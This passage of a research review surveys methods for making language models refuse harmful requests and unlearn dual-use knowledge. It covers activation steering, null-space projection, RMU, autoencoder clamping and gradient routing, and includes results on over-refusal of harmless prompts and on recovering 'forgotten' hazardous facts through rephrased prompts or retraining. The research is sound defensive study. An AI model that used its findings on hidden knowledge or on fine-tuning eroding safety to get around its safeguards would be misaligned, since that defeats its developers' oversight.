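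*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested Surgical, an existing method of this kind that subtracts a component associated with mistaken refusals from the refusal direction, on seven types of jailbreak and the harmless questions from XSTest. In Llama-3.1-8B, Surgical raised the refusal rate on jailbreaks from 48% to 83%, but lowered the share of harmless questions that the model answered from 92% to 62%. In Gemma-2-9B, that share rose from 82% to 88%, but the model still refused only 42% of the jailbreaks. Maskey and colleagues found that mistaken refusals on different tasks did not share one direction in Llama, which may explain the poor outcome there.

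Keeping several traits from interfering with each other is also difficult. Ong and colleagues cite research on personality traits in which making the steering vectors orthogonal did not eliminate the interference.

Ogasawara and colleagues, whose change of coordinates only partly separated warmth from sycophancy, also tested closely related pairs, such as seeking power and cooperating with other AI systems. They set one trait to a chosen level, then did the same for the other. With ordinary directions, the score for the first trait varied by 0.98 on average (one standard deviation) as they changed the second, while the score for the second varied by only 0.36 as they changed the first. With orthogonalised directions, both figures were 0.83. The order in which they set the traits no longer mattered, but the interference remained and was now spread over both traits.

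### Steering only when a condition holds

*Conditional steering* leaves most inputs alone:

h′ = h + αv if s(h) is above a threshold, and h′ = h otherwise

Here s(h) scores how closely the activation resembles those of known harmful prompts. The edit has no side effects on a harmless prompt that stays below the threshold, whichever of the four explanations would otherwise apply.

But the same overlap can affect the score. The harmless activation that set off the monitor in the worked example would also trigger the edit. A shared component or a contaminated estimate can cause such false alarms too, and any input that triggers the edit receives it at full strength. A harmful request that scores too low receives no protection.

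Sheng and colleagues found a severe side effect when they tested a conditional method called CAST. In Llama-3.1-8B, CAST raised the refusal of jailbreaks from 48% to 81%, and the model still answered 90% of the harmless XSTest questions. But its accuracy on GSM8K and on a harder set of maths problems fell to zero, as it did in the other two models they tested. They attribute this to CAST's condition, which seems to have classified the maths problems as malicious. CAST was a competitor to their own method, and a better threshold might have avoided the problem. A developer who checked only XSTest would have missed the loss of maths accuracy.

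### Leaving benign activations unchanged

AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose, replaces the threshold with a constraint on the edit itself. The *null space* of a set of activations contains every direction perpendicular to all of them. AlphaSteer computes its edit from the activation with a matrix Δ:

h′ = h + λΔh

The matrix should make Δh close to zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal direction r for malicious ones. To keep Δh near zero for benign prompts, Sheng and colleagues first project each activation onto the null space of a large sample of benign activations. They then use regression to find the matrix that best maps the projected malicious activations to r.

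Suppose every benign activation is a multiple of b = (0.6, 0.8). The projection keeps only the component along c = (0.8, −0.6). The harmless activation (3, 4) has no component along c, so the edit leaves it unchanged. The harmful activation 5u = (5, 0) has a component of 4 along c. If Δ produces r/4 for each unit along c, this activation receives the full r.

Sheng and colleagues' method restricts which activations receive the steering vector, whereas orthogonalisation restricts the vector itself. The refusal direction can therefore overlap with b without affecting benign prompts. In a real model, however, benign activations extend at least slightly in almost every direction, so the method keeps the directions in which they extend least. Edits to benign activations are then small but not zero.

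These are the results without and with AlphaSteer:

| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless XSTest questions answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 91.9% | 92.4% → 91.2% | 81% → 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% → 97.3% | 97.2% → 95.6% | 96% → 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% → 98.2% | 82.0% → 79.2% | 79% → 79% |

Adding the same refusal direction to every prompt made Llama refuse all the jailbreaks, but it answered only 4% of the harmless XSTest questions. GSM8K accuracy fell to 65% in Llama, 1% in Qwen and 0% in Gemma. Most of the damage therefore came from adding the direction to prompts that did not need it. The results also suggest that the activations of malicious prompts contain components that rarely appear in those of benign prompts, even though steering along the refusal direction can severely impair performance on benign tasks.

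Other researchers have adapted the idea. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that process images as well as text. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) constrains the weight updates during safety training instead of editing activations. It uses examples of common-sense questions, maths and code to define what training should preserve.

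Dang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DNAlign*, project the added vector instead of the activation. They find the main directions of the model's final-layer activations on neutral prompts and remove them from every safety correction. They report that this reduced harmful outputs and preserved fluency in two models of about 7 billion parameters. The method is closer to orthogonalisation with many protected directions than to AlphaSteer, and its guarantee is weaker than AlphaSteer's. A correction perpendicular to a neutral activation still changes that activation, and the model computes its next-token scores directly from the result.

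AlphaSteer protects against packing, contaminated estimates and disruption on prompts that resemble the benign sample, because it barely changes their activations. It must fail when a harmful request's activation lies entirely within the space that benign prompts use. A question about the toxicity of a pesticide might produce the same activation whether a farmer or a poisoner asks it. The projection would then remove everything that could trigger a refusal. Keeping more directions would make the method more sensitive to such requests, but would also change more benign activations.

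The edit may also affect benign prompts unlike the sample, as there is evidence from other methods that side effects can grow on unfamiliar inputs. Yang and colleagues compared English prompts with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish on Gemma-2-2B. For most methods, the gain in the target concept changed only modestly, but the loss of relevance to the question was larger in the other languages for 11 of 13 methods, and the loss of fluency was larger for nine. With difference-of-means steering, the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 2. They did not test null-space methods, so it is unclear whether a benign sample in one language would protect prompts in another.

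## Can dangerous knowledge be removed without damaging related knowledge?

Steering changes how a model uses its knowledge, but a model that refuses a question may still contain the answer. *Unlearning* targets the knowledge itself, changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, specified knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that it has long been unclear whether unlearning methods remove information from the model's weights or only make it harder to access.

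Hiding knowledge may be enough if people can use the model only through a company's service, where the company controls the safeguards. It gives weaker protection when anyone can download the weights. If a method leaves related abilities intact, that may be because it only hid the dangerous knowledge and did not change the knowledge those abilities also rely on.

### Why dual-use knowledge is the hard case

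A model can forget the biography of an invented author without losing much else, because little else depends on it. *Dual-use* knowledge serves both harmful and legitimate purposes. Someone developing a vaccine and someone planning a biological attack would use the same vocabulary, rely on many of the same facts and reason about them in similar ways. They might differ only in the last few steps, or only in their intent.

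Harmful and benign uses share a component here, so a wider model or better prompts would not remove the overlap. If both uses need the same fact, the developer has to choose whether the model should keep it.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced what became a standard test of unlearning, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The first version had 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Questions about actual weapons would have helped attackers, so the test instead covers precursors to that knowledge, components of it and closely related topics.

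Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. In biology, the lowest level is general knowledge, such as what mitochondria do. The middle level includes expert virology, and the highest is knowledge of bioweapons. WMDP tests the middle level. Li and colleagues aim to make the highest level inaccessible by removing the middle one, while keeping as much of the lowest as possible.

Even a perfect method would therefore remove some legitimate expertise from the model. Li and colleagues tried to limit this loss by writing questions mainly about offensive knowledge, but they accept that unlearning may harm defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity. They suggest that developers could give approved users, such as virology researchers and security professionals, access to the original model.

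They also argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. This follows only if the score fell because the knowledge was removed.

### Scrambling activations on dangerous text

Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method, which became known as *Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (RMU). It uses a *forget set* of texts about the dangerous subject and a *retain set* of texts that the model should process as before. RMU trains a few of the model's layers to minimise

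‖h(forget) − c·r‖² + α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h is the activation in the model under training and h₀ is the activation in the original model. The first term pulls activations on the forget set towards a vector of length c in a random direction r. When c is large, this obscures what the activation would otherwise have represented. The second term keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values, and α sets the weight of this term.

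Neither loss term refers to any particular fact. A model can satisfy both by learning to recognise text that resembles the forget set and scrambling its activations there, even if every fact remains in its weights. Arditi and Chughtai, in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), concluded that RMU mostly works this way, by flooding the residual stream with "junk" in hazardous contexts.

The retain set determines which harmless knowledge RMU protects. Researchers have often used Wikipedia articles, which keep the model's activations on general prose close to their original values but include little of the science closest to the forget set. A harmless question about virology may be closer to the forget set than to an average Wikipedia article. If so, RMU may scramble the model's activations on that question too.

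*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) applied RMU to Gemma-2B, a small chat model from Google. The model then answered far fewer WMDP biology questions correctly, while its performance on unrelated exam questions was almost unchanged. But it also chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25% before the edit. Phi-3 Mini similarly favoured one option when O'Brien and colleagues steered it too strongly. The low WMDP score may therefore partly reflect a disrupted ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

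### Why switching off a biology latent did nothing

Farrell and colleagues wanted a method whose workings they could inspect, so they tried to make Gemma-2B unlearn biology by editing the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The model answered 44% of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, but only 172 correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. To exclude lucky guesses, they tested unlearning on those 172.

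For a case study they chose a latent that is active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation, and a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Whenever the latent became active, they replaced its value with a fixed one:

| Value given to the latent | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: the model still chose the correct option, A, with over 99% probability |
| −5 | Very little |
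| −10 to −15 | Option A became less likely and option C more likely |
| About −20 | The model chose option C with over 99% probability |

Accuracy on unrelated exam questions did not fall at any value down to −30. Farrell and colleagues also picked latents at random from those active on the question. Most of these either had no effect on the answer or caused large side effects.

Zeroing this latent failed, which suggests that the model did not need it to answer the question. One likely reason is that the relevant information also reaches the answer by other routes. A single latent may be as dispensable as a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, the number was between 44 and 273, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网),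 in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026).

A model stores its facts about a subject such as evolution in its weights, not in the latent that detects the subject. The latent may indicate only that the current text concerns evolution. Zeroing it removes that signal from one layer, but later layers can recover the subject from the rest of the activation.

Clamping the latent to a negative value is closer to steering the model away from the subject than to deleting knowledge. The latent is never negative in normal use, and its highest recorded value was 10.88. Zeroing it therefore moves the activation by at most 10.88, while clamping it to −20 can move the activation by almost 31, to a value along this direction that ordinary text does not produce. The model's new answer is consistent with steering, because a model that had only lost the fact should have become unsure, not confident in a wrong option.

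A control experiment gave mixed evidence about whether the direction matters. Whenever the biology latents fired, Farrell and colleagues pushed the activation along the directions of random latents instead. In Gemma-2-2B, the random directions caused much less unlearning than the biology latents' own directions and damaged general text prediction more. In the older Gemma-2B, they worked just as well, so disruption alone could explain that model's drop in WMDP accuracy.

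On Gemma-2-2B, clamping several autoencoder latents lowered the WMDP biology score about as much as RMU did. Clamping caused larger losses than RMU on unrelated exam questions but raised prediction error less on ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues had chosen latents that are rarely active on ordinary text, so the edit probably did nothing on most of it. They conclude that either the autoencoders or the editing method would have to improve a great deal before such methods could compete with fine-tuning. They also note that the edit leaves the weights unchanged, so the model still contains the knowledge.

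None of these tests measured damage to related knowledge. The unrelated questions covered US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. The latent in the case study represents natural selection, which is as important in school biology as in biosecurity. A model edited in this way might therefore do badly on harmless questions about evolution without scoring lower on these tests.

### A narrower trigger

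Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to reduce the side effects by applying the edit less often. They found that latents are seldom exactly zero, so clamping a latent whenever it is active also affects many harmless texts. Their first version, Clamp Prime, raises the threshold slightly. Their second, Refusal Clamp, checks several biology latents and, if any exceeds the threshold, clamps one other latent, whose automatically generated label concerns refusal.

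They combined forgetting and retention in one score. For each test, they first calculated the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that survived the edit:

R = (accuracy after − 25%) / (accuracy before − 25%), with a maximum of 1

score = R(harmless test) × (1 − R(dangerous test))

A perfect score is 1. For each method, these are the results with the settings that gave the highest score on Gemma-2-2B:

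| Method | WMDP biology | Four MMLU subjects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.81 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.80 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.82 |

Khoriaty and colleagues report better retention than the earlier clamping method of Farrell and colleagues, but not better than RMU, which preserved the MMLU score completely. Refusal Clamp lost the most on MMLU and has the highest combined score only because it pushed the WMDP score closest to guessing. The latents also had an advantage in the comparison. The team selected them by contrasting dangerous biology with safe biology, but gave RMU only Wikipedia text as its retain set, so RMU had less opportunity to learn the difference between the two.

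Disruption probably explains much of the forgetting here too. Refusal Clamp sets its latent to −500, far below anything the model would produce on its own. A negative value also pushes against the refusal direction, so it should not make the model decline to answer. When the team used an automated attack to try to obtain a dangerous answer, both the Refusal Clamp model and the RMU model produced gibberish. This prevents a harmful answer, but a model that had only forgotten some virology would still write coherently.

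### Unlearning at the boundary between harmful and benign requests

A retain set of general text doesn't protect the benign science most closely related to the hazardous knowledge. Ronchetti (2026) addressed this in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* with 2,595 matched pairs of requests. Each pair contains a hazardous request and a benign one from the same field, such as exploiting a software vulnerability and checking that a patch has fixed it.

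The method protects the space that the benign requests use. At each layer it edits, it finds the directions that account for 95% of the average squared length of the benign activations. As in AlphaSteer, a projection P removes the part of an activation that lies in this benign subspace, so the edit acts only on what remains. Here, though, the edit is a permanent change to the weights, ΔW:

new output = Wh + ΔW·Ph

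The protection is incomplete because the edit can still act on the remaining 5% of squared length, which corresponds to about 22% of the length of a typical benign activation.

Ronchetti tested two ways of choosing ΔW on four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The more successful one trained the last quarter of the layers to make passages about hacking less likely. These are the results before and after training:

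| Model | Hazardous requests answered | WMDP-cyber accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Qwen answered far fewer hazardous requests but scored almost as high as before on WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of the benchmark. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusing and does not erase the facts. The SmolLM3 results support this, because that model hardly ever refused before training and did not start afterwards. Granite was the only model whose WMDP score fell a lot, and its MMLU accuracy fell by 20 points.

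The models still answered almost all the matched benign requests, but Ronchetti counted answers without checking whether they were correct. Granite answered 99.8% of the requests even after its large loss on MMLU, so the measure can miss serious damage to knowledge. A control version of Qwen, trained without the projection, also showed no loss on this measure, so the high answer rates are not strong evidence that the protection works.

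Ronchetti edited only the last quarter of the layers, reasoning that matched hazardous and benign requests share much of their representation in early layers and separate mainly in later ones. If this is right, a developer could edit only the later layers and leave the shared vocabulary and concepts alone.

The evidence for this claim comes mostly from earlier research on what different layers do. The new measurements cover only the size of the benign subspace at the inputs to the edited weights, which fell from 11.7% of the dimensions in the first quarter of the layers to 8.0% in the last quarter. A smaller benign subspace leaves more room for an edit, but the hazardous activations could still lie inside it.

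The residual stream measurements do not show a consistent trend even in the size of the benign subspace. Between the middle of the network and about three-quarters of the way through, it grew from 61 to 468 dimensions in Gemma and shrank from 867 to 639 in Granite. A direct test would measure how much the hazardous activations extend outside the benign subspace at each layer, and try the same edit in earlier layers. Separation in later layers is a plausible assumption, but these experiments have not established it.

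### Closely connected facts

Some facts may be harder to remove than others because of how they connect to a model's other knowledge. Shah, Hu and Le (2025) studied this in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, using facts about Harry Potter and US senators. They called the connections between facts "entanglement" and estimated them from how often people, places and events appear together in books or Wikipedia articles.

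They scored each prompt by the names it mentions. Each mention adds 0.85ᵏ, where k is the number of links between that name and the nearest central figure. A prompt that mentions one central figure and one minor figure two links away scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72. They compared these scores with how often four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, recalled the facts correctly.

| Model state | Correlation between connectedness and recall |
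|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After training on generic continuations | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| After training directly against the facts | −0.25 to −0.14 |

The first unlearning method teaches the model to continue a prompt about Harry Potter with text that could come from any story. Well-connected facts were still the easiest to recall afterwards, which suggests that the method hides the facts but leaves the connections in place. The second method lowers the probability of the text the model should forget and penalises changes to its predictions on other text. After this method, the best-connected facts were the least likely to survive.

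Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to shared weights. If a fact depends on the same weights as many other facts in the forget set, training against each of them damages those weights further. By the same reasoning, the most connected dangerous facts in dual-use fields probably also share weights with ordinary science, so a method that removes them most thoroughly may also do the most damage to that science. The experiment did not measure this damage, since it tracked only the facts that the models were meant to forget.

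The correlations are also modest. The strongest, 0.51, explains only about a quarter of the variation in recall. To test causation, the team rewrote prompts to raise or lower their scores without changing the question, and recall moved in the direction each method's correlation predicted. But rewriting a prompt changes its clues as well as its score, and doesn't change how the model stores the fact. The test is therefore weaker evidence about the model's internal structure than about how it responds to prompts.

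### Hidden knowledge in unlearned models

In their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget the WMDP-cyber material. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

Some evidence comes from scoring the same questions in two ways. In the usual test, the model chooses A, B, C or D, and ifeng reports that some unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The second test drops the letters and compares the probabilities the model gives to the texts of the four answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

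If the model had lost the knowledge, it should have done badly on both tests. According to Shone and Dunlap, some methods teach the model to disrupt its own processing of text on the forbidden subject, while others let it compute the answer and suppress it near the output.

A model that ranks the right answer first among four can recognise it, but might not be able to produce it unaided or use it in a long task. "Most of the questions" can mean little more than half, so some of these models' knowledge may have been lost and some only hidden. The other nine models did not pass this threshold, but a different test might still show that they have the knowledge.

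Other studies have also found that the result depends on how researchers question the model. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a post from Microsoft Research, describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested successful forgetting but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, though this maximum does not describe a typical case.

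*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) compared eight methods on WMDP and found that RMU and TAR held up against altered prompts, while ELM did not. This resistance is useful protection, but the model may still contain the knowledge. If a model scrambles its activations whenever it detects a subject, rewording the question may not recover the knowledge as long as the subject is still detectable.

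Feng, Xu and colleagues raise a more general objection in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (2025). They found that some tests give the model substantial new information. If a test teaches the model part of what it was supposed to have forgotten, a correct answer afterwards does not show that the knowledge remained after unlearning. This weakens some of the earlier evidence that unlearning is shallow. The objection does not apply to comparing answer probabilities, because that method involves no further training and gives the model only the question and the possible answers.

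### When low side effects mean little removal

Researchers usually judge an unlearning method by plotting the drop in WMDP accuracy against the drop in MMLU accuracy. A method looks precise if the first is large and the second small. RMU looks very precise in Khoriaty and colleagues' results, where it lowered accuracy by 27 points on dangerous biology and not at all on the four MMLU subjects. But if RMU mostly makes the model scramble its activations whenever the model detects the subject, those figures measure how well the model detects the subject and do not show that dangerous and harmless knowledge occupy different weights.

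In Ronchetti's experiments on the four models, accuracy on WMDP (hazardous knowledge) and MMLU (general knowledge) either stayed nearly constant on both or fell on both. In Granite, raising the protected share of benign activations from 95% to 99% reduced the drop in MMLU accuracy from 20.1 to 9.1 points, but it also reduced the drop in WMDP-cyber accuracy from 10.3 to 5.1 points. At both settings, MMLU accuracy fell by nearly two points for each point lost on WMDP-cyber, so stronger protection weakened the edit without making it noticeably more selective.

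Small side effects may therefore partly mean that little was removed. It is unclear how much of the apparent precision this explains, because the same pattern in Granite could come from general disruption of multiple-choice answering. Comparing the 23 models that Shone and Dunlap tested could help answer this. If the models that still rank the right answers first also have the smallest side effects on ordinary cybersecurity questions, hiding knowledge rather than removing it accounts for much of the apparent success. If the other models have side effects that are just as small, more selective removal may be possible.

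Such a comparison would need better measures of both forgetting and damage. In steering experiments on 16 models, Harabor, Ye and colleagues found in *Ghost Hunt* (2026) that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss harm to a model's written answers. For dual-use subjects, researchers would also have to check whether those answers are correct in the nearest harmless field, such as vaccine research or software defence, rather than in unrelated subjects such as history or geography.

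A model that never learned the dangerous material would be a useful reference point. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that removing selected data before training was effective and selective in protein models, although further training might undo the effect. Protein models are much narrower than language models, but the result suggests that some dual-use abilities can be separated from related ones if developers intervene before the model learns them.

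## Do harmful and benign learning share the same weights, and can training separate them?

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its activations. If learning to give harmful answers changes the same weights as learning something useful, removing the harmful behaviour is likely to damage the useful ability too. Researchers first looked for this sharing in existing models. More recently, they have trained models to keep two kinds of knowledge separate, which lets them test directly whether sharing causes side effects.

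### Weight changes from helpful and harmful training

Some methods for keeping a model safe during fine-tuning assume that safety training changed the weights along a limited set of directions, a subspace specific to safety. If so, a developer could fine-tune the model for a new task and filter out any change along those directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

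They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its aligned version, which had been trained for safety and helpfulness. For each weight matrix, they split the difference into perpendicular directions, ranked them by how much of the change each accounts for, and took the top ones as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful data.

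To compare two weight changes, they took just enough top directions from each to account for a chosen share of its squared size, and calculated

overlap = (sum of squared dot products between the two sets of directions) / (number of directions in the smaller set)

The result is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller set lies entirely within the space spanned by the larger. If each set has only one direction, the result is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions.

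Harmful fine-tuning and alignment training push safety in opposite directions. If safety had its own subspace, these two should overlap most, because the measure squares the dot products and so ignores their sign. Every pair overlapped more than random subspaces would, but maths and harmful fine-tuning overlapped most. When Ponkshe and colleagues replaced alignment training with training on safe responses alone, maths and safe-response training overlapped most.

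Filtering also failed. After fine-tuning on the mixture, removing the part of the change that lay along the alignment directions lowered harmfulness and maths accuracy together. It lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, and it did not reduce harmfulness any faster.

This seems to be because changes along the top directions strongly affect behaviour whatever the model is learning. In Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuning on the mixture raised maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping only the changes along the top half of the alignment directions gave 65% and 1.69, compared with 64% and 1.57 for the same number of random directions. Filtering on the alignment directions therefore limits both benign and harmful learning.

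These results count against a broad subspace that contains safety and little else, but they could easily miss a narrow one, because a single refusal direction would hardly affect an overlap calculated from hundreds of directions. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations and found that two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with maths prompts. This test could also miss a narrow subspace, because the main directions of variation within a set of prompts may mostly reflect topic and format.

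### Neurons for safety and helpfulness

In an earlier study, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found sharing at the level of neurons. They gave three 7-billion-parameter models safety training and ranked each model's MLP neurons by how much the training changed their activations. They then ran each model as it was before safety training, but replaced the activations of the 20,000 top-ranked neurons with those from the safety-trained version. This restored over 90% of the trained model's safety, though these neurons made up only 3 to 6% of the total. Replacing the activations of 20,000 random neurons had no effect.

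When Chen and colleagues repeated the ranking with models trained for helpfulness, many of the same neurons ranked highest. The rankings for reasoning were much less similar. About 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness, and the researchers swapped these neurons' activations between the safe and helpful versions of each model. In Llama 2, giving the safe model the helpful model's activations raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 and its harmfulness score by 9.7. The reverse swap made the helpful model safer and less helpful. Mistral and Gemma showed the same pattern.

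The two goals therefore used the same neurons but needed different activations. Chen and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often accompanies safety training. But their training method may have exaggerated the sharing, because it could only multiply the activations of existing neurons by learned factors and so neither kind of training could build anything new.

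According to *SafeSeek* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) later tried to improve safety while preserving general usefulness by fine-tuning only neurons that are active on harmful requests and dormant on benign ones. Because the neurons were chosen for this difference, finding some does not show how much of a model's harmful behaviour depends on them.

### A few weights that harmful answers need

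Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, present the best evidence for separation. They worked with individual weights and estimated how much setting each one to zero would hinder a harmful answer:

estimated rise in loss = −w × (gradient of the loss with respect to w)

Here w is the weight, and the loss rises as the model gives the harmful answer a lower probability. They selected the weights with the largest estimates, excluded any that were also important for ordinary instructions, and set the remaining selected weights to zero. This removed about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the model's weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

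The edited models gave far fewer harmful answers, and the ones they gave were less useful, even when the team had bypassed the models' refusals. Scores on knowledge, maths and coding tests changed little. The largest loss was in following instructions, partly because the edited models refused too often, including on harmless questions about personal finance. Editing weights chosen using one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech.

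The edited models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. The edit therefore disrupted the production of harmful answers but left much of the underlying knowledge in place. When the team targeted factual knowledge with the same method, they could not separate it from other abilities. This agrees with the evidence from unlearning that dual-use knowledge is especially hard to remove cleanly.

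The separation seems to develop during alignment training. Across versions of OLMo-3-7B saved at successive training stages, the team could reduce harmful answers beyond the effect of refusal only after the model had learned to prefer good responses to bad ones. Aligned versions of other models also showed a better trade-off than their base versions.

The findings of Orgad and colleagues are compatible with those of Ponkshe and colleagues. Orgad and colleagues looked for a few weights that harmful answers need and benign tasks do not, and their method discards shared weights at the start. They point out that the weights they found could not produce a harmful answer alone, because that also requires general language abilities. Harmful and benign answers can therefore share most of their weights and still differ in a few important ones.

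### How benign training can reach safety

Even if safety depends on a small set of weight directions, later training may change the weights along them. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks such as maths often makes models less safe. This is surprising because, in a space of billions of weights, an update for an unrelated task should be nearly perpendicular to any small set of directions.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this is true only at the start. The gradient changes as the weights move, and the curvature of the new task's loss can turn the path of training towards the safety-sensitive directions. Suppose that training starts perpendicular to them but accelerates towards them at a rate γ. After a short time t, the distance moved along them grows in proportion to γt². The damage to safety grows with the square of that distance and with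 the sensitivity λ:

damage ∝ λ(γt²)² = λγ²t⁴

Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16. The proof covers early training and assumes that the curvature turns training towards these directions, which may not be true of every task. When that assumption holds, a filter that checks only the first update will miss the problem.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) locates some of the damage in the late MLP layers. Benign fine-tuning left the internal representation of safety in place but disrupted the step that turns it into a refusal. This fits the earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

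### Sending knowledge to a chosen part of the network

Developers can try to create separate weights during training instead of looking for them afterwards. The simplest alternative is *data filtering*, which leaves documents about the dangerous subject out of the training data. It depends on recognising those documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that found 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. Dangerous material can also appear in documents about other subjects.

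*Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the data but controls which weights learn from it. A gradient tells the training process how to change each weight to reduce the loss, so setting some gradients to zero leaves those weights unchanged. *Selective gradient masking* (SGTM) is Shilov and colleagues' version of this method. It reserves a small part of every layer for the target subject. In their largest experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

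| Text | While the model processes it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | The whole network is active | Only the reserved ones |
| Confidently labelled as something else | The reserved part is switched off | Only the others |
| Everything else | The whole network is active | All |

In the second row, the rest of the network learns to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which should remove the model's knowledge of the target subject and little else.

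Some text about the target subject will end up in the third row because nobody labelled it. Much of what the model learns from this text still goes into the reserved part, which is called *absorption* (unrelated to absorption in sparse autoencoders). This probably happens because the reserved part already handles the subject, so new text on it activates that part and the gradients change it most. The rest of the network then has less left to learn. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled target text produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than in the others, even with all masking turned off.

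One experiment measured the remaining leakage in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the capability to be removed. 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. After the reserved part was removed, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish text had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

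The larger test used a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They expressed each loss of ability as the share of training compute that an ordinary model could do without and still perform as well:

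| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

The negative figures are gains, because the compute saved by filtering went to training on other articles. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, but it made general learning slightly less efficient and damaged related subjects much more than the weak filter did. Some of this damage is hard to avoid, since articles on medicine and the environment contain biology. At any given level of performance on the related subjects, SGTM still left the model with less biology knowledge than either filter did.

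The removal was also harder to reverse than ordinary unlearning. When the team trained the models on biology again, the model unlearned with RMU, which scrambles activations, recovered its original performance in 50 steps, while the SGTM and strict-filter models each took 350.

One SGTM training run could also produce two models, a full version for approved users and a restricted one for everyone else. With the settings above, however, the full version was already poor at biology, with an 85% loss of compute efficiency. Looser settings reduced that loss to 30%, and removing the reserved part then raised it to 88%. All these experiments measured how well small models predict text, so it is still unclear how well SGTM would remove a dangerous ability from a large one.

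### A controlled test of entanglement

Researchers had long assumed that unlearning does more damage to a model's other knowledge when that knowledge shares more structure with what is being removed. Earlier tests varied the data or the unlearning method, so other differences could have caused the results. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt varied the model instead in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026).

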